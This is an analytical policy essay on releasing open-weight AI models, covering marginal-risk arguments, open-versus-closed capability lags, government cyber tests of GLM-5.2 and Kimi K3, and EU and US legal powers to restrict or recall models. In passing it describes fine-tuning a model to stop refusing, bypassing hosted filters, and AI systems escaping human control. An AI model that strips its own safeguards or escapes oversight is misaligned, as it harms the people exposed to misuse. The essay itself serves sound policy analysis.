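Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, propose tiers of release instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed models. A developer would justify wider access through rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. They consider ideology, precedent and commercial pressure insufficient reasons to publish a model.

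If "precedent" includes other companies' releases, the tiered proposal's requirement is stricter than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek places a model at L1 because a stronger open-weight model already exists, and then asks only for the usual assessments. Under the proposal, the developer would still have to show that its own model is safe.

The proposal also assigns the burden of proof differently in uncertain cases. Suppose testers fail to make a model dangerous but aren't confident that a better team would fail too. A developer that publishes unless it finds unacceptable risk would release the model, while one that publishes only after demonstrating safety would wait. Waiting makes more sense when release is irreversible and better tests are coming. But current tests can't prove that a frontier model is safe, so requiring literal proof would keep every such model closed. A workable version of the proposal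 would have to state how much evidence is enough for each tier.

Özcan and colleagues also want investment in technical safeguards and in society's preparedness. Both could eventually make it safe to publish more capable models, which would allow a higher limit.

### Objections from supporters of open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that publishing them improves safety. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* says that researchers have limited access to the internal workings of closed models and can scrutinize open-weight models more. Tse and colleagues add that testers who hold the weights can attack a model with the same tools as real attackers.

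Giving vetted researchers the weights before publication would provide much of this benefit. Researchers can also find problems without the weights, as Fangcun AI did with DeepSeek's model through the public API. The objection still partly holds because a developer that chooses its own researchers may avoid its harshest critics. An independent body could choose the researchers instead.

Critics can also point to the lack of serious harm so far. Transformer concedes that DeepSeek's V3.2, an earlier model, was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and that there were few concrete examples of people using DeepSeek's models to cause serious harm, despite reports of some cyberattacks. But it argues that a developer still has to test each model before release, because some future model will cross a dangerous threshold and nobody will be able to withdraw it. The past record is a fair reason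 to let weak models through easily, as DeepSeek does at L1, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that can do things no earlier open model could.

Refusing to publish a model also has drawbacks for customers. Inc. Russia points out that companies with confidential data may need to run a model on their own computers. If DeepSeek kept its strongest models closed, these companies would have to send their data to a hosted service, switch to open models from competitors such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI, or keep using DeepSeek's older weights without the improvements.

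As a compromise, a developer can publish a version without the most dangerous abilities. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced abilities for offensive hacking. Such a version would suit a bank that wants to summarise private documents, but not a security team that needs the missing abilities for defence. The developer would also have to check that attackers couldn't easily restore the removed abilities.

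A company could also use safety as an excuse for a commercial decision. If it withholds the weights of its best model while selling access to that model, it may gain customers who would otherwise have run the model themselves. Companies can also have a commercial reason to release weights, since DeepSeek became popular partly by giving its models away. In either case, outsiders need to know the reasons for the decision. A developer that declines to publish a hosted model's weights should state which risk was too high and what evidence would change its mind, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

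Of the four approaches in the table, only the tiered proposal would give policymakers and standard-setters a role, while the other three leave the decision to the developer.

| Approach | What should prevent publication | Evidence needed to publish | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | Unacceptable remaining risk or, at L3, no documented safety margin | Safety assessments, including tests without service filters; a red-line analysis from L2 up | An internal ethics committee, from L2 up |
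| Tse and colleagues | A model in the red zone; yellow-zone models get only restricted or staged release | Tests after hostile alteration of the weights, and a comparison with existing tools and models | The developer, with extra authorisation in the yellow zone |
| Meta | High or Critical risk that safeguards can't reduce to Moderate in an open release | Tests without safeguards, then proof that the planned safeguards are adequate | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
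| Özcan and colleagues | Failure to demonstrate safety | A rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety | Recommendations for developers, evaluators, standard-setters and policymakers |

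## Does it matter that similar models are already available?

DeepSeek asks only for its usual safety assessments when a model is weaker than the best one people can already download, since an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains little from another source. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a method. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

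1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences. This addition is the marginal risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

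Publishing a model that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six couldn't show that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

Assessing marginal risk doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and run it on a laptop. They found little from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and there was no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully.

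The second finding is out of date. It depended on defenders keeping better tools than attackers and on the balance between them not changing dramatically. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for Firefox that were public but hadn't yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned fixes for six releases into working one-click attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. The method behind the 2024 finding still works, but the finding itself can't justify a release in 2026.

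Kapoor and colleagues also say that their method can't settle a release decision by itself, because it doesn't weigh benefits or account for unforeseen dangers. Missing those dangers matters more when a release is irreversible. An existing rival already makes certain known abilities available, but the new model may have others that nobody has tested.

A release also adds less benefit when similar models exist. In the earlier break-even calculation, if rivals already supplied 90% of both the harm and the benefit, the break-even probability for open weights would stay at 1%. A developer that discounts only the harm will therefore make its release look better than it is.

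### What withdrawal achieves when substitutes exist

If a release adds little harm because similar models are already available, withdrawing the model will also prevent little harm. Suppose users do 100 units of harm a month with a model, but would do 90 of those with other models if it were withdrawn. The release then added only 10 units a month, which is also the most that withdrawal can remove.

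In June 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 within days of the US order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. On 23 June, the administration was still debating how to bring Anthropic's models back, while people in Silicon Valley praised GLM-5.2 for matching the older Opus 4.8 at working independently (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026).

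GLM-5.2 was only a partial substitute, though. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 11 of 32 steps on average, while the US models best at hacking completed 28.5. Withdrawing a leading model can therefore still deprive attackers of some hacking capability, provided they could get past its safeguards.

Withdrawal can also push customers towards a model with weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2 cost as little as a quarter of the price of leading US models, so businesses that had lost Fable 5 had a reason to try it. There seem to be no public figures on how many did.

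### Small additions, large total

The marginal-risk argument has a more basic problem when many developers use it in turn. The fictional regulator from the section on setting limits tolerates an extra 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a mass-casualty attack. In that example, novices without AI passed one stage of the attack 4% of the time, and a model that raised this to 6% added all of the risk the regulator would tolerate.

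If the regulator compares each new model with the best one already available, the second model may raise the pass rate from 6% to 8%, the third to 10%, and so on.

| Open-weight releases so far | Novices who pass the stage | Total added chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 5 | 14% | 1 in 2,000 a year |
| 10 | 24% | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| 20 | 44% | 1 in 500 a year |

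Suppose a regulator lets each new model raise the pass rate by up to 2 percentage points over the models already available. Twenty releases could then raise the rate from 4% to 44% with every one approved, though the regulator would have rejected a single model that raised it that much. A limit on relative increases is worse, because if each model could multiply the pass rate by 1.5, five releases would be enough to go from 4% to 30%.

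Suppose the regulator notices the problem after ten releases. If the models are hosted, it can bring the pass rate from 24% back to 6% by ordering the nine strongest off the market. Removing only the strongest would lower the rate to 22%, and removing any other single model would not change it. If people have downloaded the weights, the regulator has none of these options.

A fixed baseline would prevent the accepted risk from drifting upward with each release. Google's critical level for weapons uses such a baseline, comparing a model's effect with a world without generative AI. Developers of later models would object, correctly, that merely matching an existing ability adds nothing to the total risk. A regulator could therefore limit that total and enforce the limit against any model that raises the highest available level of ability.

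### Why a hosted rival is a poor baseline

An open-weight developer might compare its model with hosted models as well as downloadable ones. Kapoor and colleagues allow this, but they want the analyst to examine the hosted model's defences instead of assuming they work. SecureWorld's *Alert* contrasts Mythos, which Anthropic or a regulator can switch off, with GLM-5.2, which anyone can run without a vendor monitoring its use.

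Suppose 100 attackers ask a hosted model for help and its filters stop 90 of them. An open-weight model with the same abilities would help all 100. Releasing it would therefore enable 90 more attackers, even though a comparison of the two models' test scores would put the marginal risk at zero. If the company hosting the first model later repaired its filters or withdrew the model, the difference would grow to 100.

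The non-profit SaferAI tested how large this difference might be. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos, who also worked on the framework by Campos and colleagues, said that the most capable models aren't necessarily the riskiest.

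Refusals are only a rough guide to risk. A skilled attacker might have tricked Opus 4.7 into helping, and if GLM-5.2 had refused, somebody could have trained it to stop refusing. The unfinished benchmark also makes the comparison of hacking ability less certain. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, was less critical of GLM-5.2's safeguards and security, which it called "mixed" (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

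The weaker a hosted model's safeguards are, the fairer it is to use that model as a baseline for judging an open release. If a bypass has been public for months and the company hasn't fixed it, attackers already have most of what an open release would give them. An open-weight developer that relies on this argument should show that the bypass works and explain why it expects the company never to fix it.

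### When every developer cites the others

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models before publishing it. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that eight other models, including Kimi K2.7, could produce the same attack code. Each comparison may be accurate, but the practice becomes circular if developers start citing models that nobody has released yet.

Suppose two companies are each ready to publish the weights of an equally dangerous model. Each expects the other to publish soon and concludes that its own release adds no danger. Both publish, creating a permanent danger that neither would have accepted alone. A developer should therefore treat a rival's open model as already available only once other people hold its weights.

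Even under that rule, the first company to release a model has to justify the whole increase in risk, while a company that publishes an equal model a week later has to justify almost none. This gives each company a reason to wait for a less careful one to release first. The first open-weight model with a dangerous ability also deserves far more scrutiny than later models with the same ability.

The argument that similar models are already available can also lower standards for hosted models. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China's Kimi K3 fuels fears safety curbs are holding back US AI* described worries that American safeguards were a handicap. If US companies loosened their filters in response, the next open-weight developer could cite the looser hosted models as its baseline.

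### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates of how soon an open-weight model will match the best model depend partly on what counts as a match. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared models on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day since January, it found the most recent date on which the best model overall wasn't significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the older model.

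Epoch AI thinks it may be understating the gap between open and closed models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more aggressively for the public ones, and companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, which may degrade the open models and make the gap look larger than it is.

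The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks it matched a model from nearly seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

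| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. The October figure may be an early sign that open models are taking longer to catch up, but Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

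A single benchmark can give a very different impression. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Fable 5 (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). A developer could find a measurement to support the claim that its model added nothing, or the claim that it was months behind.

All these figures also compare what models can do, not what the public can get from them. If a model lags six months behind a hosted model with good filters, attackers haven't necessarily had the ability for those six months, because the filters may have blocked them.

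### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and reported on 23 July that it was well behind the leading US models but ahead of GLM-5.2 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
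| Score for writing attacks on known browser flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Browser flaws through which the model could run any code it liked | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once it is inside them. In their earlier tests, four publicly released models, all closed, had managed this. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

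How much risk K3 added therefore depends on which model it is compared with. It did nothing new compared with the leading closed models, but it gave anyone with enough hardware an ability that no downloadable model, including GLM-5.2, had shown in these tests. The closed models were also tested with their safeguards switched off, so attackers using the public versions would get less help than the scores suggest. GLM-5.2 is the better comparison for an irreversible release, and K3 did add some risk relative to it.

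It's hard to tell how much it added. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. At 10%, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, so repeated attempts would be riskier against a real company. AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

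Other reports made K3 sound stronger. Observatorio Global UDLAP repeats a claim that K3 found 23 of 26 known security flaws and performed almost as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is consistent with the government tests, because finding a flaw is easier than building a working attack on it. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned on launch day that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might exaggerate K3's reliability.

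The public argument was mostly about power and competition. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Axios quoted a commentator who replied, in effect, that American chief executives wouldn't lobby against open models unless they feared the competition. Both may be right about the other side's motives, but those motives are little help in judging K3's risk.

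Moonshot also had a practical reason to publish K3's weights. Within three days of the launch, demand had exceeded its computing capacity and it had stopped taking new subscribers. With the weights public, other companies could host the model too. Moonshot published them on 27 July as promised, in a file of 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Most people can't run a model that large at home, but they can rent access from someone who can.

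### Using the delay to prepare

If open-weight models follow closed ones within months, refusing to publish a model can only delay the spread of its abilities. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", the period between when people know what a leading model can do and when attackers can freely get the same ability.

Toner's argument depends on the best model getting more expensive to train every year while any given level of ability gets cheaper to reproduce. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. To keep a given ability scarce, a government would have to watch more developers, and smaller ones, each year. Toner thinks this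 would threaten freedom and still fail. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear controls, which could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Bernardi and colleagues sort the useful preparations by the point at which they interrupt an attack. For a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, they suggest:

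- Avoidance makes the attempt harder, for example by hiding staff contact details.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example through training and warning software.
- Remedy limits the damage after a success. A company might keep false documents on its servers so that a thief can't tell which ones are real.

A society that adapts well can tolerate more capable open models. Adaptation is therefore more than a fallback for when restrictions fail, and supporters of open weights have good reason to fund it.

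Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases of models with new abilities, and researchers can get better at forecasting those abilities, so preparation starts sooner. She warns that the buffer may still be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make existing public models much better at hacking. She is also less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

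Axios reports that Z.AI planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their strongest hacking models.

Two weeks is enough for security partners to fix some urgent flaws, but not for a hospital to replace old equipment. Suppose hospitals need a year to prepare for a new kind of attack, and open models reach that ability six months after closed ones. Hospitals would then be six months short. A two-week delay would cover about a thirteenth of that gap, and only if no other developer published an equal model first. Because any one developer could cut the delay short this way, a longer delay requires an agreement among several companies.

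The right delay also depends on how long it takes to prepare defences against the danger. A software company can distribute a fix in days, while vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take years. A developer might therefore publish a model that is good at hacking much sooner than one that is equally good at biology. In both cases, tying publication to the state of the defences would make more sense than announcing a date at launch, as Moonshot did.

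Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests one such condition. GLM-5.3 worked out its attacks from fixes that were already public, so finding flaws faster wouldn't have been enough to protect users. They needed to receive the fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws. A developer could measure how long its model takes to turn a published fix into an attack, and keep the weights private until the makers of widely used software can deliver updates faster than that.

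## What does the law require before release, and can it order a withdrawal?

A developer that keeps a model's weights private until software makers can keep up with it does so voluntarily, and can stop as soon as a competitor publishes first. A law could bind every developer at once. As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union, California or New York sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk at release. EU law comes closest, because it combines a duty to reduce serious risks with a power to take a model off the market.

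### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers (the companies that put models on the market) of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model counts as one of these if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against attack. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, but doesn't need permission to release the model.

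Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, such as technical documentation for the authorities. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, as the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) also states. Companies that release such models must meet the Article 55 duties even if they publish the weights under an open licence.

Somebody who modifies a downloaded model can become the provider of the new version, with duties limited to the modification. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less. The person most likely to make a published model dangerous therefore has no duties as a provider, and the original company has to account for such modifications in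 its own assessment.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request under Article 93 that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. Its AI Office can first test the model, and can start a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments that the Commission may then make binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

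The Act doesn't tie this power to a stated level of risk, so a provider can't tell from the text how dangerous a model would have to be before the Commission ordered it off the market. Before it requests safeguards, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" based on an evaluation. For a restriction, withdrawal or recall, the article's only condition is the general one that the measure must be necessary and appropriate.

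### What "recall" can mean for downloaded weights

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products that companies build on models, but not for models themselves, so readers have to work out how the terms apply to models. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall is any measure that aims to get a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. Because both definitions refer to a measure's aim and not its result, a provider could arguably carry out a recall in good faith without recovering any copies.

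In practice, a provider could take down its own download page, ask other sites to remove their copies, and warn the businesses it knows to be using the model. European authorities could also put pressure on those businesses, since a bank or hospital is easy to locate and has legal duties of its own. But the Commission's authority covers the EU market, and copies on private disks or in other countries would keep working.

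A car recall works because owners want a free repair and the authorities know who the owners are. Someone holding the weights of a recalled AI model would lose something useful and get nothing in return, and the provider has no list of holders, so a recall would work best on the users the Commission was least worried about. The provider may also have no right to tell holders to stop using the model. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek mostly uses, has no clause that lets the developer cancel it.

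The Commission's power to restrict a model's availability is much more useful before publication than after. The notification rule should give the Commission some warning, since training ends well before most releases. But the Act doesn't require a decision at that point, so the Commission would have to notice the danger and act in whatever time the developer left before release.

### A limit that the company writes

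The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act, although signing it isn't conclusive evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act and must show some other way of meeting them.

A signatory to the safety chapter commits to specify criteria for acceptable risk and to decide on that basis whether to develop, release or use a model. The process has four steps:

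1. For each systemic risk, the company defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. It can add risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and why doing so will keep the risk acceptable.
3. It applies the tiers with a safety margin. The margin must allow for the model's abilities improving after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and for safeguards that people get around or switch off.
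4. It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

The code sets no separate limit for open weights, but a company that followed these steps honestly should end up setting one. For an open-weight model, the margin would have to allow for users who remove the filters and improve the model's abilities after the company can no longer withdraw it.

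The code also requires safeguards that can withstand pressure such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the company plans to release the model. It lists staged access as a possible safeguard, including not offering the weights for download at first. This is the same as hosting a model for a while before publishing it, the plan that did best in the earlier calculations.

The code's weakness is that the company writes its own criteria. The code sets no minimum for the margin and no maximum for the risk, so a company can treat any risk as acceptable if it can justify doing so. The AI Office receives the company's framework, and a report on each model before release, so it can object to a justification it finds poor. How much the code improves on the companies' own vague definitions of tolerable risk will depend on how often the AI Office objects.

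The EU AI Office's code accepts the argument about similar models in its security commitment, which exempts a model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little. But each strong open-weight release can also remove another company's duty to guard its hosted model, and the code's opening commitments don't specify which capabilities count. A cautious signatory would compare its model with the downloadable one separately for each danger, as DeepSeek does.

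### California's vetoed limit

California nearly enacted a legal limit on release risk in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Courts regularly apply standards like "unreasonable", even though they aren't numerical, and a developer would have had to defend its judgement to someone outside the company.

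The bill also required a developer, before starting training, to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which would have stopped the training and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a covered model. This could have stopped some copies that the developer couldn't.

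The shutdown duty would therefore have stopped mattering once a developer published a model's weights, but the limit on unreasonable risk would still have applied to the decision to publish. That seems right, since a developer can always decline to publish a model but would have had no way to shut down the published copies. Opponents feared that the risk limit would discourage open releases, because a developer could face a lawsuit over what strangers later did with its model.

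Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection has become stronger as it has become cheaper to reproduce a given ability. The second applies poorly to published weights, because nobody knows in advance what setting a downloaded model will be used in.

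### What the state laws require now

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 without the limit or the shutdown duty. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 calculations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to recognise a dangerous capability and how it considers them when deciding whether to release a model. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

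Large developers choose their own thresholds, but the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which includes breaking its published framework. This makes a voluntary limit partly enforceable. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore relax an inconvenient limit and then release the model legally.

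New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, went further and would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that ban and brought the law close to California's. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter period than California's.

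Illinois legislators passed a third frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from Rep. Trahan's office, groups SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as closely related state laws. The summary describes their shared subject as transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. These measures help outsiders judge a release but don't limit how much risk it may carry.

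California's and New York's laws treat open weights much like hosted models. A company that plans to publish weights files the same kind of documents, and neither law requires a larger safety margin for open weights or gives officials a specific power to have a model withdrawn. Disclosure can still influence the decision to publish weights if it comes early enough for someone to object. But California's SB 53 allows a company to publish its report on the day it releases the model, which is too late for open weights because they can't be withdrawn once published.

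### Monitoring without a brake

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, considered whether open weights needed special rules. It judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. It concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but didn't rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence on the risks, evaluate it against set indicators, and act if the results justified it.

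That position was defensible for the models of 2024, and it would have left open the option of restricting later ones. But a monitoring policy works only if someone can act after a bad test result and before the weights are published. UK AISI and CAISI reported their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot published the model's weights, and their report had no legal effect on the release.

The NTIA wrote its report under the executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. His administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 instead encouraged open models, partly to make American ones standard worldwide. Competition with China has shaped policy since then. In *AI #179 Part 2*, a commentary from the summer of 2026, thezvi writes that the White House considered banning Chinese open models while the Commerce Secretary met American laboratories to discuss how US open models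 could catch up. The commentary also mentions a draft White House framework for testing frontier models that was nominally voluntary.

A ban on Chinese models would restrict models based on their origin. It might stop American businesses from using a particular model, but attackers would not obey it, and the weights would still be available elsewhere. No permanent federal rule has replaced the NTIA's advice with a test of how dangerous it is to publish a model's weights.

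### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Most of it resembles the state laws. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations would publish reports and disclose serious incidents, and larger ones would also publish a framework and pay for yearly audits. The largest, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years, would need continuous assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, describes it as mainly a visibility bill, with "a big stick attached".

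The bill defines an acceptable level of risk. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

The bill's definition of acceptable risk is the break-even rule from the earlier calculations, and it has the same flaw. It would allow a developer to publish a model's weights at once even if hosting the model for a month first were worth much more, because it leaves out the value of what the developer could learn by waiting. Releasing the weights can count as a "substantial modification" under the bill, which would require a new public report, but the same definition of acceptable risk would apply.

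It is also unclear how strictly the definition would bind anyone. Trahan's office describes it as the benchmark for the verification organisations' assessments. thezvi, after a quick look at the bill, criticised it for not requiring anyone to reduce catastrophic risk below some level.

The bill deals more carefully with the argument that similar help is already available. Information doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can get it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot, which would prevent the circular reasoning in which developers cite each other's models. That rule covers only information. For help with weapons, the bill refers only to assistance that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that any help a rival's downloadable model gives is already public.

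### The emergency power

Section 8 would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could block a release or end one already under way. An order could apply to everyone or only to certain users, purposes or means of access, and it could depend on whether particular safeguards are in place.

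An order would go through two stages. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand or, if the danger was too urgent, a chance to fix it promptly afterwards. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days. The Secretary would then have to decide within 30 days of the request and would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence.

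The Secretary could then issue a 90-day final order based on a written finding. Each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary would have to state in every order which restrictions apply and what would end them. The penalty would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill would be a clear improvement on the export-control order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic and its critics complained mainly about the lack of a stated standard and published findings, and the bill would require written reasons and notice to Congress within three days. It would also be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials couldn't use export controls for that purpose. They could still cite another ground, such as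 use by a foreign military, unless a court decided that the catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason.

Some of the protections are weaker than they look:

- No court could review the facts behind a provisional order until a final order replaced it. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted about 18 days. An order of that length could begin and end under the bill without any judge considering whether it was justified, except on constitutional grounds.
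- The Secretary would need a technical assessment before a final order only if the department had published relevant testing methods. This gives the department a reason not to publish any.
- An "imminent" catastrophic risk means one that is "present or impending". Since a catastrophic risk is already defined as a risk of harm, a literal reader could call any such risk present, even if the harm were years away. A court might well read the word more narrowly.

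The power is also limited when the weights are public. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. The developer would have to take down its page, and a site that knowingly kept distributing the file on the developer's behalf could probably be bound too. The order would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights a month earlier, because that person isn't acting in concert with the developer.

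The order would also cover versions that people make by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model, and later models trained in substantial part on its answers. This would stop a developer from re-releasing a suspended model under a new name. But the clause doesn't add to the list of people the order binds, and section 8 doesn't mention recovering copies. The developer might argue that the Secretary must lift the order, because restoring one download page adds little risk when the file is available on many others.

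### Where the bills stand

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July and sent to two House committees the same day, with no further action by early September. The main dispute over the bill is about preemption, or federal law overriding state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in the areas that SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 cover.

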